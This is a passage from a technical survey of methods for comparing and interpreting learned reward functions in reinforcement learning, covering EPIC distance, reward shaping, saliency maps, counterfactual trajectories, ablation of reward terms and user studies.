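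Researchers also need the other reward's exact definition, including the discount and the conditions that end an episode. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that only one of the ten publications it examined described all of this thoroughly. If the fitness function helped select one of the rewards, the fitness scores should come from new runs. *MLREF* (2026), which describes a system that assembles rewards from reusable pieces of code, found that simplified versions of the system often picked rewards that did well in validation but worse in the final test.

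### Changing the environment

Rewards that disagree can still produce the same policy. In the two-state example with a start at x, R and the altered reward have the same best policy, so cross-evaluation finds no difference. If we make it impossible to stay at y, the policy trained on the altered reward stays at x, which earns no reward under R. Ruling out the best policy therefore reveals that the rewards disagree about staying at x. Gleave and colleagues did a similar test when they evaluated learned rewards in a maze with a moved wall.

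In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain why such disagreements are common. A designer checks that the reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the agent later meets others, such as new kinds of terrain. The paper's method therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than a full statement of it, and has the agent avoid risks in unfamiliar situations.

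It isn't obvious which changes to test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that chooses test environments for the designer. In experiments with a simulated designer, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or using those a heuristic rated most difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward being tested caused the car to crash.

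Each new environment requires more training, and some differences these tests reveal will never matter in practice. For example, if physics always allows the agent to stay at y, the disagreement about x is harmless to an agent that learns the best policy.

### Grouping several rewards

When comparing more than two rewards, distances can reduce the amount of training needed. Suppose five learned rewards form a group of three and a group of two, with rewards in the same group within 0.10 of each other and the two groups about 0.6 apart. A researcher could first cross-evaluate one reward from each group. Gleave and colleagues similarly suggest inspecting one reward in a group closely and using the regret bound to draw conclusions about the others, but in practice the bound is usually too loose for this.

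A group can also contain a bad reward. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, Mirage and the regression reward were at most 0.053 apart with random coverage, by the triangle inequality. They would have been grouped together, although policies trained on Mirage failed.

A large group of rewards can be wrong because methods that learn from the same data can share an error, although Gleave and colleagues expect larger groups to be more likely to be correct. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on screens from the video game Seaquest and found that it relied mainly on the score displayed on the screen. Other methods trained on those screens could learn the same shortcut, and their rewards would then form a large group. Jenner and Gleave write in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that comparing learned rewards by EPIC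 distance cannot show whether any of them is correct.

A group of rewards can also help locate disagreements. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) scores pairs of trajectory segments by how evenly a set of N rewards splits over them:

disagreement = 4 n₊ n₋ / N²

Here n₊ is the number of rewards that give the first segment a higher return, and n₋ is the number of remaining rewards. With ten rewards, an even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.36 and full agreement scores 0. The method uses these scores to choose which pairs to ask about. It doesn't require any policy to be optimal, but if the segments start or end in different states, shaping alone can cause a split. An error that all the rewards share scores 0, so this method cannot find it either.

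### Simplifying a reward before reading it

Shaping makes a reward hard to read as well as hard to compare, so Jenner and Gleave search through all the shaped versions of a reward for the one that is easiest to read, and plot it. They look either for a reward that is close to zero on most transitions, by minimising the average of |r| or of log(1 + |r|), or for one that changes little from one step to the next. In large environments, they represent the potential with a neural network and adjust it by gradient descent.

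In the two-state example, the shaped reward R′ is (0, −0.8, 2, 1.2) on the transitions xx, xy, yx and yy. Shaping R′ to minimize the average |r| gives about (−0.53, 0, 0, 0.53), and doing the same to R gives the same numbers. This form is much easier to read because it shows that staying at y is good, staying at x is bad, and moving between them is neutral.

When we compare two simplified rewards, the location of a disagreement depends partly on which versions we choose, because shaping can move it from one transition to another. For the altered reward, (0.07, 0, 0, 0.53) and (0, 0, −0.16, 0.44) both have the smallest average |r|. The first differs from the simplified R only for staying at x, but the second differs on three transitions. In this example, we can avoid the problem by subtracting R from the altered reward first and then simplifying the difference, which leaves only the 0.6 for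 staying at x.

Jenner and Gleave tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. They added several kinds of shaping to this reward, including random shaping, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. It worked less well on learned rewards. A reward learned from preferences still looked very noisy, and one learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning differed even more from the true reward. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the learned rewards became clearly simpler, but some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave think this noise reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because the method removed shaping from the true reward almost completely.

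They also warn that an agent may find the simplified reward easier or harder to learn from than the original. Someone who reads the simplified version may therefore understand what the reward favours but wrongly predict what a trained agent will do.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an input affect a neural network's output most. Michaud and colleagues made some maps by calculating how much the reward would change with each pixel, and others by blurring one area of the image at a time. They then edited the images by hand to test what the maps suggested.

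One of their reward models came from a grid world where the goal block appears in one of two corners, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering it. The correct rule requires looking at the image before the move to find the goal, then at the image after the move to see whether the agent covers it. The saliency map showed that the model mostly used the second image. Michaud and colleagues suspected that it was only checking whether a goal block was still visible, since the agent hides the block by covering it. They tested this with edited images:

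- With no goal block in the image, the model gave a reward of about 1.
- With two blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave about 0.
- With many blocks, it gave a negative reward.

A distance could have shown that this reward was wrong on such images, but not that it had learned to detect a missing block.

The map did not predict how trained policies would behave. In a new environment with goals in both corners, the model's outputs were clearly wrong, yet policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. This is probably because reaching a goal still raised the output, from slightly negative to about zero. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

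The Seaquest results were similar. Removing the score display made the learned reward much noisier, but policies trained on that reward earned 58% as many points as those trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present.

Saliency methods are limited because they treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the output a lot but leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the rewards of the two best states may change the output only slightly but produce a different best policy. Michaud and colleagues suggest using a measure like EPIC to develop better methods.

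### Counterfactual trajectories

Another way to examine a reward is to compare two paths that start in the same state. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs part of an agent's path with a generated alternative and shows the average reward for each. For example, if a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, a user might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

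The method searches for alternatives that are useful as explanations. It favours pairs with a large difference in reward, short and similar paths, and starting points where the agent's choice matters. It also favours alternatives the agent might plausibly take and that differ from earlier examples.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on one learned reward, in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. A neural network stood in for the human user. It trained on 800 pairs of paths, each described by 46 hand-chosen features, then predicted the rewards of new paths. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they explained at most about 36% of the variation. Random alternatives led to much lower correlations. A large difference in reward was the most important criterion for the network, but people may need other things, such as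 shorter examples.

Wehner and colleagues explain one reward at a time, but their method could also compare two. One could search for pairs of paths that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Both rewards would need canonicalising first, because the average reward on a path includes shaping.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models for language models. A language model rewrites an answer to remove one feature that may affect the score, while changing as little else as possible. Scoring both versions with two reward models would show whether the feature affects one model's score and not the other's. However, a rewrite can unintentionally change other things, such as the answer's length.

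### Removing terms from a reward's code

Rewards written as code, such as Eureka's, usually consist of separate terms. Removing one at a time can show which term causes a disagreement, without training. For example, the altered reward is R plus a bonus for staying at x, and removing the bonus lowers the EPIC distance from 0.30 to 0. If removing a term changes the correlation of step rewards but not the EPIC distance, the term probably only adds shaping. This method works less well when terms overlap, because if two terms both reward a robot for approaching a handle, removing either one may change very little.

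To find out how a term affects behaviour, researchers have to train again without it. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) did this for each of five terms in a reward for a language model that uses software tools. Whether a term looks helpful can depend on the test. Removing the term that scored the arguments of each tool call lowered the average score on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised the score on another. The paper explains that the model called tools more aggressively without the penalty for poor arguments.

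Retraining without a term doesn't show whether the term changed the aim or only made learning easier. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), removing all the auxiliary terms left a reward based only on the quality of the final answer. The model began calling tools excessively, training collapsed, and the researchers stopped the run after about 600 steps. Cross-evaluation could help explain such a result. If the model trained with all the terms also gives better final answers, the auxiliary terms probably helped it learn.

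Retraining a model with each reward term removed in turn often takes too long. *ReFIne* (2025), which trains language models to reason more transparently, removed terms only for its smallest model because a single run took about two days.

### Do these methods help people understand rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 users about TAC, which compares a reward's ranking of trajectories with an expert's. Ten said that seeing it improved their understanding of the rewards. Eight preferred the version with a plot of the two rankings, and one said the plot showed which trajectories the reward ranked differently from the expert. Two liked the number-only version least because it gave too little detail. But the plot hardly raised the share of correct choices. Jenner and Gleave, Michaud and colleagues, and Wehner and colleagues did not test their methods on users.

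Some explanations may be misleading. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), users tried to identify which of four goals a game-playing agent was pursuing. When they saw saliency maps made with a method called SARFA, their most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. These maps explained the agent's decisions rather than its reward. Saliency maps of rewards might work better, but researchers would have to test this.

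In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the features that its learned reward may get wrong, such as its distance from a laptop, and participants then demonstrate the correct behaviour. The researchers learn a new reward from these demonstrations and measure how well the trajectories it selects score under the true reward, so the test doesn't depend on what users say they understand. A similar study could show people two rewards, with or without an explanation, and ask them to predict where policies trained on each would behave differently.
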